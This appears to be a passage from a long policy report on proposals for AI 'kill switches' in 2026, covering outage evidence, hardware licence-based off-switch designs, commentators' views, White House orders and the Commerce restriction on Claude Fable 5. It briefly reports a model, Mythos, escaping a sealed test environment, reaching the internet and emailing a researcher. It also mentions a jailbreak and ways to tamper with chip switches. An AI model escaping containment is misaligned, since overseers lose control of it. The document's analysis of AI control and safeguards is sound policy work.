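Wu then compared the outages with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. Over four days, including the outage day, it was about 15% below normal. But programs already running kept trading during outages. The number of arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between exchanges, was 99% of its usual level, with a range of 96% to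 102%.

A trading program has to act within milliseconds, but a request to a large language model can take several seconds. Developers therefore used AI to write the programs and did not need it to run them. Losing the model delayed new software but left existing trading almost unaffected.

Wu's evidence comes from cryptocurrency markets, so it does not prove that a stock exchange would behave the same way. The outages also lasted hours, and developers could wait or switch to another company's model. A permanent ban on every model would leave them neither option. Still, these are observations of what happened when one company's service was lost for part of a day, whereas UNILAD Tech offered only predictions.

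### One bank and three switches

Suppose an American bank processes loan applications with an agent that runs on a frontier model rented from an AI company. The bank's programmers use the same model to write code, and the bank also has an older fraud detector on its own computers. The loan agent then starts approving applications that it should reject.

To stop one agent, the bank's security staff revoke its access to customer records and the lending system. Axios says MuleSoft's product does much the same by blocking the credentials an agent needs to reach its goals. Loan applications pile up until employees or another program can take over, and someone has to check any loan the agent left half finished. Fraud detection, trading and the bank's other uses of the model continue. None of the harms UNILAD Tech predicted follows. If the agent had been screening payments for fraud, the bank would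 need a backup, but the gap would be limited to that bank.

The more pressing problem at this scale may be that banks lack a reliable switch. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 US banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risks, 34% chose kill switches for models and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's 72% is the sum of these two groups.

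**Withdrawing one frontier model.** The AI company or a government cuts off the model for every customer. The loan agent stops even if it was working properly, and so do agents at other banks that rent the same model. Programmers lose their assistant, and the bank finds and repairs software flaws more slowly. The fraud detector and older trading programs keep running. After a few hours, the effects would resemble those of the Claude outages. After a few weeks, customers would probably have moved to a rival model, though a careful bank would have to retest its agents before trusting them with loans.

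Italy was an early example of a country losing one AI service. In 2023 its data protection authority moved against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work during the short period without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises the same study as finding no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' output.

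The evidence is mixed. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 analysis by Kreitmeir and Raschky as suggesting that the ban reduced productivity. Programmers rely on AI far more now than they did then, so a similar ban would probably hurt more today. The June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5 likewise applied to one model and left other companies' models available.

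**Switching off all AI in the country** is the only one of the three cases that matches UNILAD Tech's headline, and even then AI would still run abroad. The bank would lose its loan agent, coding assistant and fraud detector, and could not switch suppliers because every supplier would have stopped too. Hospitals would lose their risk scores. If the order covered automated trading, markets would lose many of their buyers and sellers. Fraud and market trouble could begin within hours, while the damage to cyber defence would grow as flaws went unrepaired. The severity would depend on whether the government gave warning and exempted essential services.

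It is unclear how anyone would carry out such an order. An off-switch built into AI chips could stop many large models, but it would not stop a simple fraud detector running on an ordinary computer. Even campaigners for a broad kill switch want something narrower. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes procedures for quickly shutting down advanced AI systems that become too risky. The group says its separate proposal to cap computing power would leave 99% of AI development unaffected.

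### Where UNILAD Tech had a point

A blunt switch could do serious harm, partly because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. In the British survey reported by 凤凰网, outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing arrangements. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these outside systems. A firm that does not know what its supplier's software relies on may not find out until that software stops working.

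Ordinary software has already caused the sort of disruption UNILAD Tech described. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone appointments. Losing whole computers is worse than losing one AI service, but the failure showed how quickly trouble at a shared supplier can spread. Breeden mentioned it when she asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems.

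If the United States switched off its own models, American companies and armed forces would also lose tools that their competitors still had, because China would not have to do the same. Trump emphasizes America's lead in AI, so he would be unlikely to support such a plan.

These objections have little force against a switch for some agents. Our imaginary bank could stop its loan agent without taking the model away from anyone else, then restart the agent after correcting the fault. China would gain nothing from the stoppage. A badly designed switch could still cause problems, such as cutting off an agent halfway through a payment or letting a hacker shut down a working one. Banks can reduce those risks by testing the switch, limiting who can use it and keeping a backup for essential work.

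## How campaigners, experts and commentators answered

On 16 April, the day UNILAD Tech warned its readers about a kill switch, the Future of Life Institute welcomed Trump's support for one. In *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, said that "President Trump is exactly right". The American group campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies and opposes building AI far more capable than humans.

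Aguirre agreed with Trump but went further, saying that advanced AI systems need an off-switch so that humans never lose control over them, and that software alone would not be enough. Bartiromo had asked about hackers, banks and "some of these AI agents", and Trump had not mentioned chips or loss of control.

Aguirre began with the banks, saying that Mythos had shown how exposed the financial system was to AI that can hack, and that more capable systems were coming. He argued that if companies build highly superhuman AI, people will need to be able to control it through the hardware.

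This argument has a gap, because Mythos's hacking skill shows what people could do with the model, not that it will escape their control. Aguirre left the link mostly implicit, but a model that can find flaws in every major operating system could probably also find them in the software meant to shut it down. The institute had more direct evidence that it left out of the statement. Its newsletter *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster* mentioned Anthropic's report that Mythos had got out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge.

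The newsletter told its more than 70,000 subscribers that Trump had endorsed a kill switch "for AI systems", again omitting the limit to some agents. A summary on the news site PulseAugur was less accurate. Its headline, *Future of Life Institute backs Trump's call for AI hardware kill switch*, attributed Aguirre's idea of using hardware to Trump, and its text called him a former president.

### How a chip could need permission to run

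A hardware off-switch is a shutdown mechanism in the chips that run AI, rather than in the software. The main designs work by withholding permission to run because, as Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie's chip would stop unless someone kept approving its use, much as a train stops when the driver lets go of a safety handle.

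Petrie would build thousands of tiny "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would control a small piece of circuitry that the chip cannot work without, and would go through these steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the circuitry it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to approve the chip's use.
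3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign that number and sends back the result, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts its circuitry until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie put the chance of a new number matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about one in ten trillion trillion. The large number of blocks defends against tampering, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimated that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip.

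How fast the switch works depends on how much work each licence covers. If a licence covers 12 hours of work and the authoriser refuses the next one, the chip could run for up to 12 more hours. That is a long time in an emergency, since Mythos could build a working attack overnight. Shorter licences would stop a chip sooner, but then a brief network failure could shut down chips in legitimate use. Petrie suggested licences lasting days for this reason. They would be better at denying chips to a smuggler than at stopping an AI system during an attack.

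The switch also can't stop one agent alone. Petrie's blocks count operations regardless of their purpose, so withholding a licence would halt every program on the chip. A bank with one faulty loan agent would do better to revoke that agent's passwords.

Trump's answer left open who would hold the secret key, and supporters of the idea have not settled the question either. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre wrote that by default the key holder, or "governor", would be the company selling the chips, though a design could require signatures from several parties. Petrie left the choice open but suggested domestic regulators or a group of countries with an agreement.

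### An idea from export controls

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had proposed chips that need authorisation more than two years before Trump spoke, in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip would check that the chip had up-to-date software and, where required, a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Axios returned to the proposal in September 2026 under the heading "The proposed ultimate kill switch".

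CNAS was mainly concerned with smuggling. American export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and a licence that needs renewing would make a smuggled chip much less useful. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, supported time-limited licences for the same reason in a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*.

Aguirre wanted a similar mechanism for a different problem, an AI system that its rightful owner can no longer control. A special chip is less obviously necessary there, because an owner who wants to stop a system can usually cut the power, and cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account. The chip matters most when the owner refuses to cooperate or nobody knows where the computers are. For instance, a chip licence could stop a criminal who runs a model on private machines, if the authoriser knew which chips the criminal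 had.

### What the institute had built

Aguirre called hardware control "entirely feasible" and said the institute had "prototyped these capabilities itself". The prototype does less than this suggests. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes it as a project with the start-up Mithril Security. In the scenario, the owner of a valuable AI model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own computers. The model sits inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor whose contents the borrower cannot read. The enclave reports how much the borrower uses the model, and the owner can shut it off.

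This switch worked on one leased model, and the model's owner controlled it. It did not disable the chip, and nobody tested it on an AI system that was trying to avoid shutdown. The demonstration ran on Intel's general-purpose processors rather than specialised AI chips. The institute wrote at the time that it was "not necessarily deployable as is", because of its performance and some attacks on the hardware that still needed fixing. Wired, in an account that CNAS (2024) reproduced in part, also described the demo modestly, as showing how an Intel security module could restrict unauthorised use of a model.

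In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review dated 7 April, Ansari (2026) is less optimistic about the technology. Ansari grades 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use, and places hardware off-switches among those that still require research, meaning that they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack the kind of Intel enclave that the institute used. NVIDIA's equivalent on the H100 protected work on only one chip at a time, whereas companies train frontier models on hundreds or thousands of chips together.

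Aguirre and Ansari were partly judging different things. The institute had shown that a remote switch can work, while Ansari asked whether one would keep working when a determined owner attacked it. Aguirre's argument depends on a switch that can withstand such an attack.

The switch would also take years to develop and deploy. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate security, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. If the firms had started on the day of Trump's interview, the switch would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034, after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

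### The iPhone comparison

Aguirre said AI chips already have the same sort of hardware that protects face data on an iPhone and lets its owner shut the phone down remotely. He was broadly right about the components. CNAS had also used the iPhone as an example, and found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA had many of the features an operating licence would need. CNAS (2024) later called Apple's security module "highly reliable".

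The iPhone comparison is weaker on who gets locked out, because a hardware off-switch would let somebody else lock a chip against its owner rather than help the owner lock out a thief. That owner may have a well-equipped laboratory and plenty of time. CNAS acknowledged that companies do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

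NVIDIA had rejected the phone comparison in a 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that the comparison "doesn't hold water" because features such as "find my phone" are optional software that the user controls. It likened a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to object, since customers may avoid chips that someone else can turn off.

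NVIDIA was right about the remote lock but less right about the rest of the phone, because Apple's hardware also checks that the phone runs only an approved operating system, and that check is not optional. NVIDIA also wrote as if a kill switch would be secret, whereas CNAS proposed a licence that buyers would know about.

An iPhone also has to receive the command to lock, so a thief can delay the lock by keeping the phone offline, whereas Petrie's chip would run out of allowance if its owner kept it offline. An expiring software licence is a closer match to the chip, and CNAS made that comparison too.

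### Old chips, foreign chips and stolen keys

Nobody can add Petrie's security blocks to a chip already in a data centre. CNAS suggested updating the built-in software of exported chips as a stopgap, and Aguirre's essay said existing chips had the hardware for a first version. This might work with an American cloud company that wanted to comply, but it would be much weaker against an owner prepared to tamper with the chip. Old chips may also stay dangerous for longer than expected, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Aguirre acknowledged that these efficiency gains could eventually make limits on computing power largely irrelevant.

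The reply to the problem of foreign chips is that very few companies can make the best ones. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them. CNAS concluded that only a few countries would have to agree. Ansari warned that this advantage may not last, because China is spending heavily on its own chip industry, though assessments of its progress vary widely. An American off-switch could speed up that progress by giving foreign buyers a reason to choose Chinese chips.

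NVIDIA's main objection was that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers". According to Petrie's analysis, a hacker who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the switch but not shut down anyone's chips. Destroying every copy of the key would be worse, because it would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposed keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. NVIDIA also pointed out that its products are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, though CNAS wanted licences primarily for specialised data-centre chips, which would leave most such equipment unaffected.

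NVIDIA also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US National Security Agency project to encrypt communications while still letting the government decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The parallel is imperfect, because Clipper gave officials access to private communications, while an operating licence need not reveal what a chip is computing. But both schemes depend on someone guarding an extremely valuable key.

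Governments might misuse that key. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a system that would let chip-producing states, above all the United States, turn off their computers. Aguirre conceded in a footnote to his essay that, within one country, his scheme would look a lot like nationalising computing power, but he thought it much safer than a government merging with the AI companies.

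The usual answer is to divide control of the key, but this helps less than it might seem to. If five governments held keys and each licence needed three signatures, no single government could stop the chips, but any three could by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, as in one version that Ansari describes, each government could stop the chips alone. Ansari found no prototype of such shared control over AI training, and listed how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

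### Woods says there is no simple switch

Ngaire Woods, founding dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, drew almost the opposite lesson from Mythos. In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, which the commentary service Project Syndicate published on 29 April 2026, she wrote that even Trump, an "enthusiastic deregulator", had "conceded" that there should be a kill switch. She continued, "But such a simple solution no longer exists, if it ever did."

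One machine-written summary of Woods's article says that Trump backed kill-switch legislation. Woods did not write that, and Trump did not say it in the interview. The mistake may come from combining his remark with her call for national regulation. Woods linked to the Reuters story and, like Reuters, did not say the switch would apply only to some agents.

Woods's account of the danger implies a reason to think a kill switch is impossible, though she did not argue the point at length. She feared both malicious people and AI models "run amok", and expected abilities like those of Mythos to spread. Once many people have copies of a capable model, no single switch can stop every copy. This is a strong argument against relying on a master switch, but it hardly counts against a company shutting down its own agents, which is still possible and closer to what Bartiromo asked about.

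Her alternative was to prepare for attacks that nobody could call off. Experts from the G20 countries on cyberattacks and biological threats would begin meeting regularly, much as G7 finance officials do, so that they would already know one another in a crisis. She wanted the other countries to go ahead even if the United States or China refused. The experts would then design a system through which companies, researchers and governments could report dangers quickly. Each government would also require AI models to meet basic safety standards, set by independent auditors, before anyone could buy or use them. Her proposals don't rule out a kill switch, and an auditor could well check whether a company can shut down its model.

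### Who should have the power

The British technology site TechRound asked six people the legal question of whether governments should have the power to switch off the most powerful models, and who should hold that power. Its undated article, *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, does not mention Trump's remark, but it discusses Mythos, so it was part of the same debate.

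Mike Litvinenko, who runs the company Eximion, was the clearest supporter. He wanted AI companies to have their own emergency stop, but would give the formal power to a public body with technical skill, a clear standard of evidence and supervision by the courts. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, of the retailer EZContacts, also wanted a switch but trusted neither companies nor any single government with it, so he proposed an independent international authority.

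Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs thought AI was best regulated inside the companies that make it, and pointed to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then tried to blacklist the company. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation. The case makes the worry about misuse more concrete, because a government willing to punish an AI company this way might be tempted to punish one with a kill switch too.

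Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer, objected that a kill switch assumes a central point of control, which AI lacks because people can copy and modify models. Mitchell preferred independent, real-time audits with enforcement powers. Mitchell also said no government could legally halt a frontier system already in use, though Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 suggests otherwise. Mitchell described SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, as an attempt to require kill switches that the government could access, but the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models.

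Ryoji Morii of the firm Insynergy identified the hardest problem, which is that too few people controlling the switch can abuse it, while too many will make it useless in an emergency. The five governments with a shared key would face this trade-off. Morii wanted rules on when to intervene and a record of why someone had stopped a model. The sixth contributor, the Cambridge lawyer Demetrius Floudas, discussed a possible treaty on AI risks and did not say who should hold a switch.

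Two of the six clearly wanted an outside body to have the power, and neither would have given it to a president. The six were chosen by a website and are not a representative sample, and several work in business rather than AI policy.

### The Economist, Wagman and the missing opponents

Other commentators focused more on what Mythos had changed than on the switch. On 17 April, Political Wire's *America Wakes Up to AI's Dangerous Power* (2026) quoted The Economist's argument that America's "free-wheeling treatment of AI" seemed to be ending. The magazine said that AI had begun to threaten national security, which unnerved officials who used to worry more about overregulation, and that voters increasingly resented the technology. It concluded that a hands-off approach was no longer "politically tenable or strategically wise".

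The passages Political Wire quoted do not mention Trump's answer, which would have been weak evidence for The Economist's case anyway. The bank meeting was stronger evidence because officials had acted there.

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thought that meeting had been too narrow. In *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* (2026), a commentary for Fortune on 22 April, she argued that fraud was the more immediate danger. Criminals can already use widely available AI to imitate a relative or an executive and persuade customers to authorise payments, so they don't have to break into the bank.

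Wagman wanted banks to detect suspicious patterns with AI, share warnings and step in before a payment goes through. She did not mention a kill switch, and a bank's kill switch would do little against this kind of fraud because it could stop only the bank's own agents. She also warned that widespread fraud could destroy trust in banks, which is close to the worst case that Bartiromo had put to Trump.

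Trump's allies said little about the remark. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, came closest to a response when he hosted Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, on his programme *War Room* to discuss the existential risk from AI. Tegmark appeared the same day on a panel hosted by Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. The two appearances show that the institute could find an audience on both sides of American politics, but not that Bannon or Sanders agreed with Trump about a kill switch.

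Free-market critics seem not to have challenged the remark in April and May, probably because it came with no proposal to oppose. Opposition came once there was a bill. In July, the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) criticized a bipartisan effort in Congress to make technology companies build kill switches into their AI systems.

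## How AI companies and the White House responded, April to June 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which would have to build or obey a kill switch, appear not to have responded publicly to Trump's remark. A general search found no reply from them, though it could have missed a short comment to a single outlet. Anthropic did decline to comment to Chiacu and Heavey, but about experts' warnings about Mythos rather than the kill switch.

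The silence is not very surprising. Trump had made no specific proposal, and Anthropic, which was suing the Defense Department at the time, had little to gain from commenting on three words from the president.

### What the companies said that week

Anthropic was willing to discuss the government's role in general terms. Its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the administration on Mythos and would do the same for its next models. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying "the government has to know about this stuff". Such briefings tell officials what a model can do but don't give them a way to stop it.

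Clark also predicted that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese open-weight models would follow a year to a year and a half later (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Anthropic's control over Mythos would matter less by then.

OpenAI made its main security announcement on 14 April, the day Fox taped the interview, so it can't have been replying to Trump. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests from security professionals than the ordinary model, such as requests to look for flaws in a program without its source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, and opened its wider access programme to thousands of individuals who had proved their identity.

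OpenAI relied on knowing its customers and monitoring their activity. It warned that it might restrict the model for customers who did not let it keep their data, because it would see less of what they did. It also wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Within weeks, the White House was making something close to that kind of central decision about Mythos.

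Anthropic used the words "kill switch" a week after the interview, but in its court fight with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that it was interfering in how the military could use its technology. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in a filing that it had no kill switch for its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no way to see or control what they did.

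Bartiromo had brought up a kill switch as a safeguard. For a military customer, a switch that the supplier controls is a danger, because the supplier might use it during an operation. Anthropic therefore assured a court that it had no such switch, a week after the president agreed that some AI agents should have one. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon can turn the models off itself.

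### The White House starts talking about safety

The White House repaired relations with Anthropic after Trump's answer but did not follow it with a plan for a switch. In February, during the Pentagon dispute, Trump had written that the administration "will not do business with them again!" On 17 April, two days after the broadcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House for a meeting that chief of staff Susie Wiles had planned to discuss Mythos. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Four days later, Trump told CNBC that the company was "shaping up", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump* (2026).

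Even David Sacks, an investor and sharp critic of Anthropic who had been Trump's AI adviser until late March, took Mythos seriously. Boak and O'Brien reported that he said on a podcast that people always had to ask whether the company's warnings were part of a "Chicken Little routine", but that this one was "more on the real side".

The administration also began to influence who could use the model. Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, but the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The column's writer disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described the arrangement as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government did not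 examine its release as closely.

In early May officials were discussing an executive order on reviewing new models before release. On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models. The next day Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said companies should release models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so Hassett was describing a much stronger power than voluntary testing. Wiles responded on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", Kahn reported.

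Fortune saw a return to the policies of Trump's predecessor. An item in *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026) on the administration's "head-spinning policy pirouette" pointed out that CAISI was Biden's AI Safety Institute under a new name. The comparison is fair on testing before release but weaker on compulsion, because Biden's order had instructed companies to test their models and share the results, while the new deals needed the companies' consent. Fortune also noted that officials now talked mostly about immediate threats to national security, whereas Biden's had worried more about ethics and existential danger.

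Fortune did not mention Trump's kill-switch answer. Neither did Platformer, which made the same comparison with Biden and put the change down to Mythos.

### The order Trump called off

Under the draft order, companies could have chosen to give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, some of whom were already on their way to Washington when he cancelled the signing.

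"We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", Binkley and O'Brien reported. He had made the same boast in April to change the subject from safeguards, and in May he gave it as his reason for dropping a safeguard, even though no company would have had to take part.

Lobbying seems to have changed Trump's mind. Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all phoned him that Thursday, according to the press accounts that Kahn drew on. Politico reported that Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice and slow the release of new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

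The first fear had some basis. Ninety days is a long wait if competitors are only a few months behind, and a company might not dare to refuse a test the White House requested. But the companies closest to the problem were prepared to accept the delay. Musk's reported opposition is a little odd, because xAI had agreed to early testing by CAISI two weeks before. He may have objected to the length of the review or to the security agencies' part in it.

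Officials had also disagreed about who should run testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to remain in charge, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn cited. Trump's supporters outside government were split. Steve Bannon was one of more than 60 people who signed a letter that week urging the president to test and approve powerful models before companies released them. This would let the government block a release, which is more than Trump had endorsed, however one reads his words "There should be".

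NPR's report on the cancellation, *Trump cancels AI executive order signing* (Shivaram, 2026), also described Trump's April answer as a call for "regulations". According to Shivaram, Mythos alarmed the administration, officials began to "use words like safety for the first time", Trump then spoke about regulations, and the order was supposed to be the result.

There is no sign that Trump's remark led to the draft order, though it came between the alarm over Mythos and the draft. Officials had summoned the banks a week before the interview, and weeks of negotiation between departments shaped the draft. The cancellation was also less of a reversal than NPR's wording suggests. In April Trump agreed to an undefined safeguard, rather than calling for regulations, and in May he turned down a specific one. Shivaram did warn listeners against seeing "a full 180" in the White House's new interest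 in safety.

### What the June order does

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The main known change was that the testing period had fallen from 90 days to 30, after which Sacks dropped his opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by a law and policy institute. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

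1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
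4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The government cannot refuse permission at any of these steps. If the testers find a serious danger or run out of time, the developer can apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center pointed out this gap, but added that a developer who went ahead without the government's approval would have to fear legal and financial retaliation.

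The order also does not authorize anyone to shut down a model or an agent after release. It mentions AI agents once, in a passage directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use them to access data unlawfully. That passage is aimed at the kind of hacker Bartiromo had described, but it provides only for punishment after an attack and no way to stop the agent during one.

The order did more to help banks than to advance a kill switch. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

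One clause of the order rules out using its testing section to create a compulsory licence for new models. The White House stressed this in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and repeated Wiles's line about winners and losers. But the clause limits only what that section authorises. A later clause preserves all powers departments already have under other laws, and within ten days the Commerce Department had used one of them to impose a licence.

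In a policy essay on 10 June, Amodei wrote that the government's early actions were "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress". He argued that it should be able to block or deter the deployment of a frontier model if outside testing found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own lead (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

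This statement was the closest that Anthropic or OpenAI came in these months to supporting a government kill switch. But Amodei wanted a power over the deployment of whole models, not a way to stop some agents.

### The government cuts off Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, the day before Amodei's essay. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

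At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately. Its other models stayed available.

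The order was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans' access to the models and affected any business whose software or agents relied on them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to look for internal tools that might still be sending requests to the suspended models.

**The danger was disputed.** According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic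 had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only a few minor flaws, which security experts already knew about. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 wrote code to exploit one of them, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The eight included Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in playing down the problem. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, and the government did not publish evidence of a more serious danger. If weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 would have done little to stop a foreign spy.

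### Whether using a model counts as an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the effect of the Commerce Department's action "a global kill switch", but did not mention what Trump had told Bartiromo.

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls to restrict a particular frontier model.

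The legal difficulty is that customers who use Fable 5 never receive the model. They send questions and get answers, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the servers that run it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether that exchange is an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to the foreigner's home country only if the technology is "released." The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

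The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling them is somewhat like handing over the model. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the original code.

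Rozenshtein was more generous to the government and thought its legal framework at least plausible, suggesting that an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not single out dangerous answers. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, then applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

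In a letter dated 18 June, lawmakers told Lutnick that the restriction appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A legal technology company sued over the restriction on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

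### How the restriction ended

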